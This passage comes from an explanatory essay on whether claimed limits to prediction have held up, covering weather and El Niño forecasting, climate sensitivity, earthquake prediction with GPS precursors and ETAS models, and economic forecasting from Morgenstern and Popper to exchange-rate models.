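independent maps. Suppose, for illustration, that α is one in ten and that the weather produces an independent map every five days, or 73 a year. Matching three features then takes about 41 years of records. Ten features take 410 million years, and 32 features take 4 × 10³⁰ years. Collecting more data hardly helps. In Platzer and colleagues' formula, halving the typical distance to the nearest match takes 2ᴺ times as many maps, which for 30 features is a billion times as many.

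Yet AI weather models make good forecasts after training on about forty years of data. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) lists ten, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, with main training periods of 37 to 42 years. Van den Dool's estimate didn't limit them, mainly because they don't look for matches. A neural network fits a smooth function that turns today's weather into the weather some hours later, and the function also works for weather maps that resemble nothing in the archive. Similarly, someone who knows that a relationship is a straight line can predict every other value from two points, while someone who relies on matching needs a stored example close to each new case.

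Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest several other reasons. Networks can learn about the weather in one region from similar events elsewhere, which gives them many more useful examples. The networks' training data leave out the small, fast motions behind the butterfly effect. The number of independent features used in the old estimates may also have been too high. Van den Dool had himself noticed that matching whole maps was a poor use of the archive. He proposed building an artificial match by combining several past maps, and in at least one application this clearly worked better than the best natural match.

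AI models do not rely purely on records, however. ERA5, their main source of training data, comes from a physics-based model that fills the gaps between observations, so the networks learn some of their physics from that model. Van den Dool's calculation still holds for its narrow target, since nobody has found two dates when the weather matched across a whole hemisphere. For forecasting from past data, the verdict is "moved" as of 2023, when Pangu-Weather and GraphCast appeared in leading journals, about 29 years after the estimate.

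### El Niño and the spring barrier

Matching current conditions to past cases also fails for slower parts of the climate. El Niño is a warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every few years and changes rainfall across much of the world. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren't the Key to Predicting the Current Case* describes a forecast based on the six past cases most similar to current conditions. Those six later developed very differently from one another, which is normal according to the article.

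Forecasts of El Niño made before the northern spring are usually much worse than those made after it. Peter Webster and Song Yang drew attention to this spring barrier in 1992. Conditions in the Pacific before spring correlate poorly with those after it, regardless of the forecasting method. A common explanation is that the ocean and atmosphere influence each other least in spring, so random winds can easily change what develops.

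Three years later, Dake Chen and colleagues reported in Science that the barrier had disappeared from their model's hindcasts of the 1980s after they changed how the model combined ocean and atmosphere at the start of each forecast. They suggested that the barrier might not be intrinsic to the climate. The improved model then failed to predict the El Niño of 1997–98, one of the strongest on record. In 2004 Chen's group published hindcasts covering 148 years, in which a later version of the model predicted the major El Niños up to two years ahead.

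Learned models have since done well in more careful tests. In 2019, Yoo-Geun Ham, Jeong-Hwan Kim and Jing-Jia Luo described in Nature a neural network that forecasts El Niño. The observed record contains too few El Niños to train a network, so they trained it first on simulated climates and then on reconstructed observations up to 1973. For 1984–2017, its forecasts of sea temperature in the central Pacific had a correlation above 0.5 with the real values up to 17 months ahead, and spring weakened them less than it weakened physics-based forecasts. In 2024, Sen Zhao and colleagues made skilful forecasts 16 to 18 months ahead with a much simpler statistical model, a set of equations linking the tropical Pacific to other oceans. A correlation of 0.5 is a low standard, though, because such a forecast accounts for only a quarter of the variation.

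Forecasts issued in real time have a less impressive record. Anthony Barnston and colleagues examined 20 models' forecasts from 2002 to 2011 and found them slightly less skilful than those of simpler models in earlier decades. The Pacific was harder to predict in that period, and after allowing for this they found a small improvement. In the spring of 2014 many forecasters expected a major El Niño that did not develop that year. NOAA says it accurately predicted the very strong El Niño of 2026 "months in advance", but that could describe a forecast made in June, when the barrier is mostly past.

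The spring barrier has weakened but not disappeared. The best verdict is "moved", because several kinds of model now show skill in forecasts made across it, although the claim of skill a year and a half ahead is based on hindcasts.

### The North Atlantic Oscillation

Winters in northern Europe depend heavily on the difference in air pressure between the Azores and Iceland. When the difference is large, westerly winds bring mild, wet and stormy weather, and when it is small, cold air can settle in. This variation in pressure difference is called the North Atlantic Oscillation. For years many climate scientists regarded it as mostly chance, though no single paper declared it unpredictable months ahead.

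The reasons were that seasonal forecasting systems had shown little skill at predicting it and that its history looked almost random. Carl Wunsch pointed out in 1999 that the record was close to white noise, a series in which each value is no help in predicting the next. This is weaker evidence of unpredictability than it seems, because it means that the oscillation's own past is of little use for forecasting, but other observations might still help, as with the coin toss.

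In 2014 Adam Scaife and colleagues at the UK Met Office and elsewhere found that they could predict the winter North Atlantic Oscillation with some skill before winter began. Their system ran 24 forecasts from around the start of each November for 20 past winters. The average forecast for each winter had a correlation of 0.62 with the observed oscillation. They traced the skill to several slow influences, including El Niño, Atlantic sea temperatures, Arctic sea ice and winds in the tropical stratosphere.

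In these hindcasts, the average of many runs also predicted the real winter much better than it predicted the model's own individual runs. This was puzzling because averaging cancels the runs' random differences and leaves the part that is predictable in the model. Since the model describes itself perfectly, that average should predict one of its runs at least as well as it predicts the real winter. Rosie Eade and colleagues, also in 2014, proposed measuring the mismatch by dividing the average's correlation with reality by the correlation implied by the predictable share of the model's variation.

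Suppose the average of a very large ensemble has a correlation of 0.6 with reality and 0.3 with the model's own runs. The ratio of these correlations is two, whereas a perfect model would give one. Squaring them shows that the average explains 36% of the variation in reality but only 9% of the variation in the model's runs. A predictability limit calculated from the model alone would therefore have been far too low, as with the forecaster who underestimated a coin's bias.

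The practical remedy is to run very many forecasts, so that the faint signal stands out, and then scale up that signal. Doug Smith and colleagues did this in 2020 for forecasts of the North Atlantic several years ahead, and found that the models' predictable signal was about ten times too weak. Researchers haven't agreed on the cause. One leading suggestion is that storms in the models do too little to reinforce the wind shifts that steer them.

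Some of the apparent skill might also be luck. With only 20 winters, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.62 runs from about 0.25 to 0.83. Antje Weisheimer and colleagues ran hindcasts for the whole twentieth century and found less skill in its middle decades than at either end, so Scaife's winters may have come from an unusually predictable period.

That whole interval is above zero, so the limit is correctly classed as "moved," about 15 years after Wunsch's paper. Forecasters will need many more winters of real-time results to know how far it has moved.

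### The upper bound on climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In 1979 another panel under Jule Charney put it between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave the same range in 2013, after 34 years of research.

Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker had offered an explanation for the lack of progress in 2007, in a Science paper called *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* On its own, doubled carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2 °C. Feedbacks amplify this. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. If f is the combined strength of the feedbacks, the total warming is

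ΔT = 1.2 / (1 − f)

With f at 0.65, the warming is 3.4 °C. Lowering f by 0.13 reduces it to 2.5 °C, but raising f by the same amount increases it to 5.5 °C. Equal uncertainty on either side of f therefore produces a long tail of very high sensitivities. Roe and Baker called this shape inevitable and argued that learning more about the feedbacks would do little to shrink the tail. In the same issue, *Call Off the Quest*, by Myles Allen and David Frame, argued that an upper bound would remain elusive and that governments could manage without one by adjusting their targets as the planet warmed.

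The formula is sound, but the pessimistic conclusion doesn't follow from it. Alexis Hannart and colleagues objected in 2009 that Roe and Baker had used an unusual measure of uncertainty. By ordinary measures, narrowing the range of f narrows the range of sensitivity almost in proportion. If f follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.13, the chance of a sensitivity above 4.5 °C is 26%. Halving the standard deviation cuts that chance to 10%.

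Steven Sherwood and colleagues took a different approach in 2020, combining three kinds of evidence: studies of individual feedbacks, warming since the nineteenth century, and climates of the distant past. Where the three are independent, their support for each possible sensitivity can be multiplied. If each makes 6 °C a third as likely as 3 °C, together they make it one twenty-seventh as likely. Past climates were especially useful as evidence against high sensitivities, because a very sensitive planet should have been colder in the last ice age than the geological evidence suggests.

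Their central estimate gave a two-thirds chance that the sensitivity lies between 2.6 and 3.9 °C, and only a 5% chance that it exceeds 4.7 °C. When they varied their assumptions, that 5% threshold rose as high as 5.7 °C. The IPCC drew heavily on this work in 2021 and narrowed its own likely range to 2.5–4 °C, so by its assessment the limit moved within 14 years.

Several researchers dispute the new range. In 2022 Nicholas Lewis reworked Sherwood's analysis with different statistical methods and some revised data, and got a likely range of 1.75–2.7 °C. James Hansen and colleagues argued in 2023 for 4.8 ± 1.2 °C, largely because they thought the last ice age had been colder than Sherwood's team assumed. In 2024 Vincent Cooper and colleagues argued that the same ice age pointed to a lower sensitivity, because the ice sheets had cooled the planet in a pattern that makes it look more sensitive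 to carbon dioxide than it is. Correcting for this gave a likely range of 2.4–3.5 °C.

The estimates can't be checked against the full warming soon, because it would take centuries to arrive. The verdict on the upper bound is therefore "contested". Most specialists accept that it has come down, but Hansen's central estimate is so high that Sherwood's team gave the true value less than a 5% chance of reaching it.

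## Are earthquakes still unpredictable?

Nobody can yet predict when and where a particular large earthquake will strike, so the limit four geophysicists declared in 1997 still holds. But seismologists can forecast how the rate of earthquakes in a region will rise and fall, especially after a large one. In the two decades before 1997, the more common mistake was to think that prediction would soon be possible.

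### When prediction seemed close

In the early 1970s many seismologists expected to be able to predict earthquakes soon. One popular theory was that rock near a fault cracks and swells before it breaks, which lets water in and changes the ground in ways that instruments could detect. In February 1975 Chinese officials evacuated parts of the Haicheng area hours before an earthquake of magnitude 7.3. *The pursuit of reliable earthquake forecasting* (Mousavi, Cattania and Beroza, 2025) describes that evacuation as the high point of an era of optimism.

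Kelin Wang and colleagues later examined the Chinese records and found that the evacuations had relied mainly on a burst of foreshocks, smaller earthquakes that come before a larger one. In July 1976 an earthquake of similar size struck Tangshan with no such foreshocks and no official warning. The official death toll was more than 240,000. Foreshocks are generally a poor guide because few small earthquakes precede a large one, and seismologists know of no feature that distinguishes the ones that do.

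In the United States, hopes of predicting earthquakes centred on Parkfield, a village on the San Andreas Fault in California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, at intervals averaging just under 22 years. In 1985 William Bakun and Allan Lindh of the US Geological Survey predicted the next one for 1988, give or take five years, and scientists filled the area with instruments to record it. The earthquake came in 2004, with the predicted location and size, but the instruments had recorded no clear warning sign.

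The five-year margin was too narrow for the evidence. Bakun and Lindh had treated the 1934 earthquake as an exception that came about ten years early. If all five intervals count equally and follow a bell curve, the 95% range for the next earthquake runs from 1966 to about 2010. That range includes 2004, but it is too wide to be much use.

Japan built a national warning system on similar reasoning about regular cycles. A law passed in the late 1970s provided for the prime minister to announce that a magnitude 8 earthquake would strike the Tōkai district within three days, and officials rehearsed the announcement on television every September. In *Robert J. Geller (BS '73, PhD '77), Seismologist*, a 2022 interview for the Caltech Heritage Project, Geller says that the earthquake never came and that in 2018 the government conceded, in what he calls very obscure language, that such precise warnings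 weren't really possible.

### The case for a limit

Geller became the best-known critic of earthquake prediction. *Earthquakes cannot be predicted* (Geller, Jackson and colleagues, 1997) argued that any small earthquake has some chance of growing into a large one, and that whether it does depends on details of the Earth's interior too fine to measure. This argument draws on self-organized criticality, the idea that the crust is always close to failure. When one patch of a fault slips, it adds stress to the patch beside it, which may hold or slip too. The earthquake's final size depends on how many patches slip.

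Each step up in magnitude makes earthquakes about ten times rarer, so there are roughly 10,000 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more for every one of magnitude 7 or more. If they all begin in the same way, a seismologist watching one reach magnitude 3 could give it only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching magnitude 7. There is some evidence that they do begin in the same way. In 2019 Satoshi Ide reported that the first seismic waves from some large earthquakes off Japan were almost identical to those from small ones at the same place.

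In an essay reprinted by the Seismological Society of America (1997), Geller suggested that a useful prediction should have a 50% chance of being right and specify the time to within a day, the place to within about 50 kilometres and the magnitude to within 0.5. Geller admitted to "pulling some numbers out of a hat", but some such standard is necessary because evacuating a city is very expensive.

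Many public predictions fell far short of this. Brian Brady of the US Bureau of Mines, for example, predicted a magnitude 9.8 earthquake off Peru for August 1981, which would have been the largest ever recorded. He withdrew the prediction when an expected foreshock did not occur. Geller also complained that many claims of success were too vague to test. A Greek group led by Panayiotis Varotsos said in 1981 that electrical signals preceded every nearby earthquake above magnitude 2.6 by a few minutes. By the mid-1990s, the group claimed to predict only earthquakes above about magnitude 5, one or two months ahead.

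The argument therefore rests on a theory and a long run of failures. The failures are fairly strong evidence, since people had tried using foreshocks, quiet periods, electrical signals and ground movement. The theory is weaker support for a permanent limit, because it comes from simplified models of the crust and "unmeasurable" describes the limits of instruments, which may improve. Geller conceded as much in the 2022 interview, saying of whether people would be able to predict earthquakes in 100 years, "my guess is no, but that's only a guess". Geller also pointed out that seismology had advanced enormously over 140 years without bringing prediction any closer.

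Max Wyss, who had spent years evaluating proposed warning signs, replied in 1997 that the failure to predict individual earthquakes did not make earthquakes completely unpredictable, and that researchers should measure how predictable they were. In 1999, Nature held a seven-week online debate on whether reliable prediction of individual earthquakes was a realistic goal. As Zhuang and Sornette recount, some contributors thought decades of failed searches had made it doubtful. Others thought it was too early to conclude this, because observations were sparse, nobody understood how ruptures begin, and research had been underfunded. A third group tried to separate what could be predicted from what could not, since earthquakes cluster in time and occur along faults.

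Ian Main, who moderated the debate, divided the subject into four levels: fixed long-term hazard, hazard that varies with time, short-term forecasts of probability, and deterministic prediction. Main concluded that the contributors broadly agreed that deterministic prediction of a single earthquake, precise enough for a planned evacuation, was unrealistic.

### Two hours of slip before large earthquakes?

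The strongest recent challenge came from two French geophysicists, Quentin Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet. In laboratory experiments, a fault starts to slip slowly and speeds up before it breaks. If real faults did this for long enough, instruments might detect it. In a conference abstract covering 78 earthquakes, Bletery and Nocquet (2023) reported finding such slip and said that better instruments could make prediction "potentially achievable". They published the full analysis, of 90 earthquakes, in Science that July.

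Slow slip on a fault should shift nearby GPS stations slightly, in a direction that depends on how the fault moves. The shift would be far too small to see at one station, so Bletery and Nocquet combined all 3,026 usable records from stations within 500 kilometres of the 90 earthquakes, which were all of magnitude 7 or more. Each record contains a station's position every five minutes for the 48 hours before an earthquake.

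For each station they calculated an expected movement g, the shift that would result if the fault slipped a little at the point where the earthquake later began. They then compared it with the recorded movement u at each time t. The dot product u·g is positive if the station moved in the expected direction, negative if it moved the opposite way, and zero if it moved at right angles. They divided each product by the square of the station's noise level σ, so that noisy stations counted for less, and added up the results:

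S(t) = Σ u(t)·g / σ²

Random errors should mostly cancel in this sum, while real slip should accumulate. Averaging 3,026 equally good and independent records would cut the noise by a factor of √3026, or about 55. According to the Space.com article *GPS satellites may be able to detect earthquakes before they happen*, Bletery estimated that instruments would need to be about 50 times more sensitive to detect the precursor of a single earthquake.

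The sum fluctuated for 46 hours and then rose for about two. Its average over the last 110 minutes was 1.82 times the highest 110-minute average earlier in the record. When Bletery and Nocquet repeated the calculation for 100,000 random periods, only 0.3% had a ratio that high, and 0.03% also had such a steady final rise. The average slip before each earthquake would have been equivalent to an earthquake of about magnitude 6.3.

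### Noise shared between stations

However, GPS stations share some errors. An error in a satellite's calculated orbit or a change in the atmosphere can make all the stations in a region appear to move together. The 355 stations that recorded the 2011 Tōhoku earthquake in Japan may therefore provide far less evidence than 355 independent measurements would.

Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard raised this problem on their blog within days. When they subtracted the movement common to the stations in each network, the two-hour signal disappeared (Owen 2023, *Do earthquakes produce signals before they rupture?*). Bletery and Nocquet (2024), in *Do large earthquakes start with a precursory phase of slow slip?*, confirmed that subtracting the shared movement erased the rise for the 31 earthquakes with enough distant stations to estimate that movement. The shared movement alone, put through the same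 calculation, produced a similar rise.

They replied that the correction might also delete real slip. Stations more than 200 kilometres away move only a little, but there are so many of them that they could contribute about 30% of a real signal. To test this, they added an artificial slip signal to real noise from the previous day, and the correction removed the signal. But with noise from other periods, the correction usually made the artificial signal clearer.

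Bletery and Nocquet also argued that there is no reason for shared noise to point towards the coming earthquake. The signal disappeared when they moved the assumed starting points 100 kilometres in any direction, and it was strong only for slip close to the direction in which each fault later moved. In a less favourable test, they shuffled the expected movements among the stations that had recorded the same earthquake, which should remove the signal of real slip but leave shared noise. The typical ratio was still 1.23, and 6.5% of the shuffles matched or beat the unshuffled result. By that measure, noise alone would do as well far more often than 0.03% of the time. The signal also weakened greatly without three of the 90 earthquakes.

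Adding 19 more earthquakes raised the ratio to 2.1, but the long, steady rise disappeared because the sum now fell in the last few minutes. Bletery and Nocquet also withdrew an earlier suggestion that an unusual oscillation had preceded the Tōhoku earthquake. They still consider precursory slip plausible, and they published their code for others to check.

Tests with other data have contradicted the GPS result. Hirose, Kato and Kimura (2024), in *Did Short‐Term Preseismic Crustal Deformation Precede the 2011 Great Tohoku‐Oki Earthquake?*, applied a similar calculation to instruments that measure ground tilt without GPS and found no acceleration in the last two hours before the Tōhoku earthquake. The GPS analysis had implied slip equivalent to magnitude 6.9, according to the Earthquake Research Institute, University of Tokyo (2025), but the tilt instruments would have detected any slip above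 magnitude 6.4. The claimed slip was therefore more than five times the largest they could have missed. The tilt instruments cannot rule out slip of magnitude 6.3, the average for all 90 earthquakes.

*Assessing precursory signals with kinematic GNSS* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is more damaging, because it shows how a false signal can pass convincing tests. It applied Bletery and Nocquet's method to data from 24 stations and found what looked like several hours of accelerating slip before the 2023 magnitude 7.8 earthquake in Türkiye. The ratio was 3.67, well above that of any of 192 imaginary earthquakes at other times. The signal was strongest at the true starting point and remained after shared noise was subtracted.

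The earthquake struck at 1:17 a.m. Universal Time, and the researchers had calculated each day's positions separately and joined them at midnight. When they processed the 48 hours as one continuous stretch, the signal vanished. It had been an error at the join that looked like slip on the right fault at the right time. Such errors cannot explain all of Bletery and Nocquet's result, since only about one earthquake in twelve should fall within two hours after midnight. But a signal that seems to match an earthquake's time and place is weaker evidence of real slip than they had supposed.

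Other researchers are still looking for signs that precede earthquakes. A seminar notice from Kyoto University (2025) describes a different method, based on correlations between stations, that detected movement before the Tōhoku earthquake using only data recorded before it struck. That method also has trouble distinguishing movement of the crust from noise shared by the stations.

Even a real two-hour signal might not allow useful predictions. Bletery and Nocquet could calculate the expected movements only because they knew where each earthquake had begun and how the fault had slipped. Suppose future instruments could detect the signal at a single fault, with a false alarm in only 0.03% of the roughly 438,000 two-hour periods in a century. A fault that produced one large earthquake a century would then give about 130 false alarms for each correct one, whereas Geller's standard allows roughly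 one.

### Forecasting the rate of earthquakes

One earthquake often triggers others, which makes the rate of earthquakes partly predictable. In the 1890s the Japanese seismologist Fusakichi Omori found that aftershocks become less frequent in a regular way. In 1988 Yosihiko Ogata built this pattern into the epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model, now the standard for short-term forecasts. In ETAS, every earthquake can trigger more, much as one infection can lead to others, so aftershocks can have their own aftershocks.

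The model calculates the expected number of earthquakes per day, λ, above some minimum magnitude m₀:

λ(t) = μ + Σ A e^(α(mᵢ − m₀)) × g(t − tᵢ)

The first term, μ, is a steady background rate. The sum then adds a contribution from every past earthquake i, which had magnitude mᵢ and happened at time tᵢ. The factor A e^(α(mᵢ − m₀)) is the number of aftershocks that earthquake should trigger directly, and it grows quickly with magnitude. The function g spreads those aftershocks over time:

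g(s) = ((p − 1) / c) × (1 + s/c)^(−p)

where s is the number of days since the earthquake, and c and p control how fast the aftershocks die away.

Suppose, for illustration, that m₀ is 3, μ is 0.02 a day, A is 0.2, α is 1.5, c is 0.01 days and p is 1.2. In normal times the region then has about seven earthquakes a year above magnitude 3. A magnitude 6 earthquake should directly trigger

0.2 × e^(1.5 × 3) ≈ 18

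aftershocks of magnitude 3 or more. They arrive at a rate of about 50 a day after one hour, 1.4 a day after one day and 0.09 a day after ten days. After 100 days the rate is 0.006 a day, which is less than the background. If one of the aftershocks has magnitude 5 and strikes twelve hours after the main earthquake, it adds its own series. One day after the main earthquake, the total rate is

0.02 + 1.42 + 0.72 = 2.16 a day

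or about 108 times the background rate.

ETAS draws each magnitude at random from the usual distribution, in which one in every thousand earthquakes above magnitude 3 exceeds magnitude 6. The chance of another magnitude 6 earthquake is therefore about 1 in 460 a day at that moment, compared with 1 in 50,000 in normal times. This estimate helps rescue teams decide whether to enter damaged buildings, but the chance is too low for anyone to evacuate a city.

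In the ETAS model, foreshocks are ordinary earthquakes that happen to trigger a larger one, and people call them foreshocks only afterwards. Zhuang and Sornette review a large body of work in which this explanation fits most observed foreshocks. Some researchers have reported more foreshock activity than ETAS produces, but Zhuang and Sornette think those results depend on how the model was fitted and on gaps in the records.

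### How much can be forecast in time, space and magnitude?

Forecasts of timing have improved most. In 2006 Agnès Helmstetter, Yan Kagan and David Jackson tested daily ETAS forecasts for southern California against a map of long-term rates. In hindcasts for 1985 to 2004, the average probability of the earthquakes that occurred was 11.5 times as high under the daily forecasts as under the map, a gain of about 2.4 nats (ln 11.5) per earthquake. Kagan and Jackson had also co-written *Earthquakes cannot be predicted*, which is consistent with this result because the gain comes mostly from aftershocks.

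Location is partly predictable even without a recent earthquake, because earthquakes concentrate on faults and at the edges of tectonic plates. How much this helps depends on the region and the detail of the map. For example, if 90% of a region's earthquakes fell on 10% of its area, a map of that area would provide 1.76 nats more information per earthquake than a map that treated everywhere alike. Zhuang and Sornette report that in organized tests of competing models, including prospective tests, the best have almost always been versions of ETAS that also let the background rate vary from place to place.

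Forecasters have made little progress with magnitude. They know how common each size is, but it isn't clear that past earthquakes give any further information about how large the next one will be. In 2019 and 2022, Shyam Nandan and colleagues forecast better with a model in which the size of an aftershock depends on the size of the earthquake that triggered it. Several later studies suggest that this apparent dependence comes from incomplete records. Just after a large earthquake, the shaking keeps instruments from detecting small aftershocks, so the recorded aftershocks seem unusually large. Two studies from 2026 used neural networks to test for the dependence and reached opposite conclusions. Zhuang and Sornette disagree about whether Nandan's group corrected thoroughly enough for the missing aftershocks, but they agree that a strong, practically useful dependence is unlikely.

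Neural networks have been much less successful with earthquakes than with weather. Mousavi and colleagues describe the improvement on ETAS as marginal. Good digital records cover only a few decades, and a given fault may produce a major earthquake only once a century, so the networks have few large earthquakes to learn from. In a 2026 benchmark by Samuel Stockman and colleagues, purely neural models did not consistently beat ETAS on five sets of Californian records.

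Combining the two approaches has worked better. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting*, gave a neural network the ETAS forecast along with the times and magnitudes of the last 20 earthquakes. It forecast the timing of earthquakes above magnitude 3 better than ETAS alone on all five Californian datasets, provided its input also included smaller ones. It did not consistently forecast magnitudes better. The test used past earthquakes, though the training data included none from the test period, and the model did not use location. The result suggests that ETAS misses some usable information about timing, most of it in small earthquakes.

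### Alerts after an earthquake has begun

Phone alerts can arrive before the shaking does, but the warning system sends them only after an earthquake has begun. It detects the first waves and sends a message ahead of the slower, more destructive ones. Those travel at roughly 3.5 kilometres a second, so they take about 29 seconds to go 100 kilometres. If the system needs eight seconds to detect the earthquake and send the alert, people at that distance get 21 seconds to take cover. People within 28 kilometres, where the shaking is often worst, get no warning. According to Cal Poly Humboldt (2023), some residents of northern California received an alert just as the shaking woke them. These alerts have no bearing on the 1997 limit, which concerned predicting earthquakes that had not yet begun.

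### The verdicts

Individual earthquakes are still unpredictable. Researchers have kept searching for a way to predict them since 1997, with much better instruments, but no method has come close to Geller's standard in prospective tests. There is good evidence that prediction is out of reach in practice, but weaker evidence that it is impossible in principle, because nobody has shown that the details that determine an earthquake's size can never be measured.

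The verdict for event rates is "replaced" because seismologists now forecast rates, whereas they once hoped to predict single earthquakes. Geller and colleagues had not called rates unpredictable, so this verdict does not count against them. California was already issuing public aftershock forecasts when they wrote.

Researchers disagree about whether earthquake magnitudes are at all predictable, but the disputed effect is small. Neither side has a method for predicting which magnitude 3 earthquake will grow to magnitude 7.

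## Was economic forecasting ever shown to be impossible?

Economic forecasting has never been shown to be impossible. The two best-known arguments that economies or societies are unpredictable in principle prove less than their authors thought. The limits that have held up best were found by testing forecasts against simple baselines. For example, economists still can't reliably forecast next year's exchange rates better than by predicting no change, more than forty years after two of them first reported the problem.

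### Forecasts that defeat themselves

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern declared that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. He argued that people who read an authoritative forecast would change their plans, which would change the outcome. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reports that Morgenstern thought this problem affected predictions about society in general. Ludwig von Mises later gave a simple example in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science* (Mises Institute). If people learn in May that a boom will last until December, they will try to sell before December, and the boom will end early.

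Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered Morgenstern in 1954, as did Herbert Simon in a separate paper about election forecasts. They showed that a forecast can change the outcome and still come true. Suppose that a ministry announces a forecast P for next year's potato price, in pounds per tonne. The higher the forecast, the more potatoes farmers plant, and the lower the eventual price p:

p = 300 − 0.5P

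If the ministry announces no forecast, farmers expect last year's price of £120, and this year's price is £240. If the ministry foresees this and announces £240, it will be wrong, because farmers will plant more and the price will be £180. But if it announces £200, farmers will plant the amount that makes the price £200.

Such a value exists whenever the outcome has fixed bounds and depends continuously on the forecast. Here, a forecast of £0 would lead to a higher price, £300, and a forecast of £300 would lead to a lower one, £150. Because the price changes continuously with the forecast, the two must be equal somewhere in between. Grunberg and Modigliani extended the argument to many variables with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

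But this doesn't show the ministry how to find the right forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that forecasters would have to know the whole reaction function, including how many people will believe them. If only half the farmers believe the ministry and the rest expect £120, the correct forecast is £216. Trial and error may also fail, depending on how strongly farmers react. If the ministry starts at £240 and then announces the previous year's price, its forecasts are £240, £180, £210 and £195, which approach £200. If farmers react three times as strongly, so that p = 500 − 1.5P, the correct forecast is still £200, but the same procedure gives £240, £140, £290 and £65, which move further from it each year.

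Without continuity, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose that a large cooperative plants potatoes only if the forecast is at least £200, and that the price is £150 if it plants and £250 if it doesn't. Every forecast is then wrong by at least £50. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a related problem in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. A statistically correct public forecast might not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless forecasters used only a very narrow class of data.

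Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that forecasters need neither continuity nor knowledge of the reaction function if they can choose their forecasts partly at random. They publish forecasts, observe the outcomes and adjust until the errors average out. The ministry could toss a coin each year and announce either £199.99 or £200. Its forecasts and the resulting prices would both average about £200, although each forecast would be off by about £50. Perdomo shows that forecasts can pass very demanding tests of this kind and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. The method also needs many trials under the same conditions. Halving the error takes about four times as many trials, and an economy has only one outcome a year.

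Morgenstern himself helped find a forecast that could stay true after it was published. His 1928 book used the example of Sherlock Holmes, who is fleeing Professor Moriarty on a train to Dover and must decide whether to get off early at Canterbury, while Moriarty tries to guess his choice. If Holmes hears a definite prediction, he will do the opposite and make it false. In 1944 Morgenstern and John von Neumann solved the problem with probabilities. With the payoffs they assumed, Holmes should get off at Canterbury 60% of the time and Moriarty should go on to Dover 60% of the time. Neither man can gain by changing his plan, even if he knows the other's odds.

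Morgenstern was right that forecasts can change outcomes, but forecasters have since gone beyond the limit he set. Published surveys of American forecasters have predicted economic growth better than simple statistical baselines, at least for the current quarter and the next.

### Can anyone predict what people will discover?

The philosopher Karl Popper made a different argument from principle in 1957. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and nobody can scientifically predict that growth, so nobody can predict the course of history. Popper was attacking grand theories such as Marx's, in which capitalism necessarily gives way to socialism. McDonough (2021) notes in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* that Popper conceded the argument "does not refute the possibility of every kind of social prediction". Economists could still predict that certain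 developments would follow under certain conditions.

Popper's argument depends on his claim that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the idea with someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. To explain the prediction, this person has to describe a wheel, and has then already invented it. But the example applies only to predicting what people will discover, not when they will discover it or how fast a field will advance. Popper's claim also rules out knowing a result in advance but not estimating its probability, since a scientist can give a 70% chance to a result that no experiment has yet confirmed.

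Rescher (2012), in *The problem of future knowledge*, argued that much future knowledge is inscrutable today, but saw no inherent difficulty in predicting that somebody will make a certain discovery. The online essay *Unpredicatibility of the Future of Science. Against the Received Wisdom* adds that people can often judge whether an experiment will answer a question without knowing what the answer will be. For instance, physicists designed the Large Hadron Collider to cover the energies at which they expected either to find the Higgs boson or to rule out the simplest version of the theory, and they found the particle in 2012.

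Forecasters can also extrapolate rates of progress. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this with hindcasts of the costs of 53 technologies, extending each one's average trend and measuring the error. In their basic model, the logarithm of the cost, y, changes each year by a constant trend μ plus a random shock n:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The combined effect of independent shocks grows with the square root of time, so if a typical annual shock is 10%, it is typically about 50% after 25 years. A steady 10% annual decline would cut the cost by more than 90% over the same period. A forecaster who knew the trend exactly could therefore become more confident over time that the cost would be lower, but less sure of its exact level. In practice the trend is also uncertain, which makes long forecasts considerably worse.

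Popper objected to such forecasts because trends aren't laws and can change when conditions do, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains. Farmer and Lafond agree that trends sometimes break, but their measured errors include past breaks, so their forecasts allow for new ones about as often as they happened before. Using the record of many technologies, they estimated a roughly 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. By 2024 the modules cost less than half their 2013 price. One good forecast proves little, and most of the evidence is from hindcasts, but the method does give a probability that others can check.

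Popper's limit is best classed as "replaced". Forecasters still cannot predict the content of a truly new idea, almost by definition, but they can estimate the pace of progress, which is what most forecasts of AI progress are about.

### Exchange rates

In 1983 Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff tested the leading models of exchange rates, which used variables such as money supplies, interest rates, inflation and trade balances. Their monthly data ran from March 1973, when the major currencies had begun to float, to June 1981. They fitted each model to the data up to a given month, forecast the dollar's value against the mark, the yen and the pound up to a year ahead, then moved forward a month and repeated the exercise. They compared the results with a random walk, which here means a forecast of no change. None of the models reliably beat it, even though their forecasts used the actual later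 values of the other variables, which no real forecaster would have had.

*Exchange Rate Models Are Not as Bad as You Think*, a 2007 paper by Charles Engel, Nelson Mark and Kenneth West, disputed what the test showed. The apparent advantage of using actual later values could be a flaw, because a modeller could make the results arbitrarily better or worse by rewriting the same equations. Standard models also imply that exchange rates should nearly follow a random walk. In these models, today's exchange rate s depends on the fundamentals f, such as money supplies, that traders expect in each future period:

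s = (1 − b) × (f₀ + b f₁ + b² f₂ + …)

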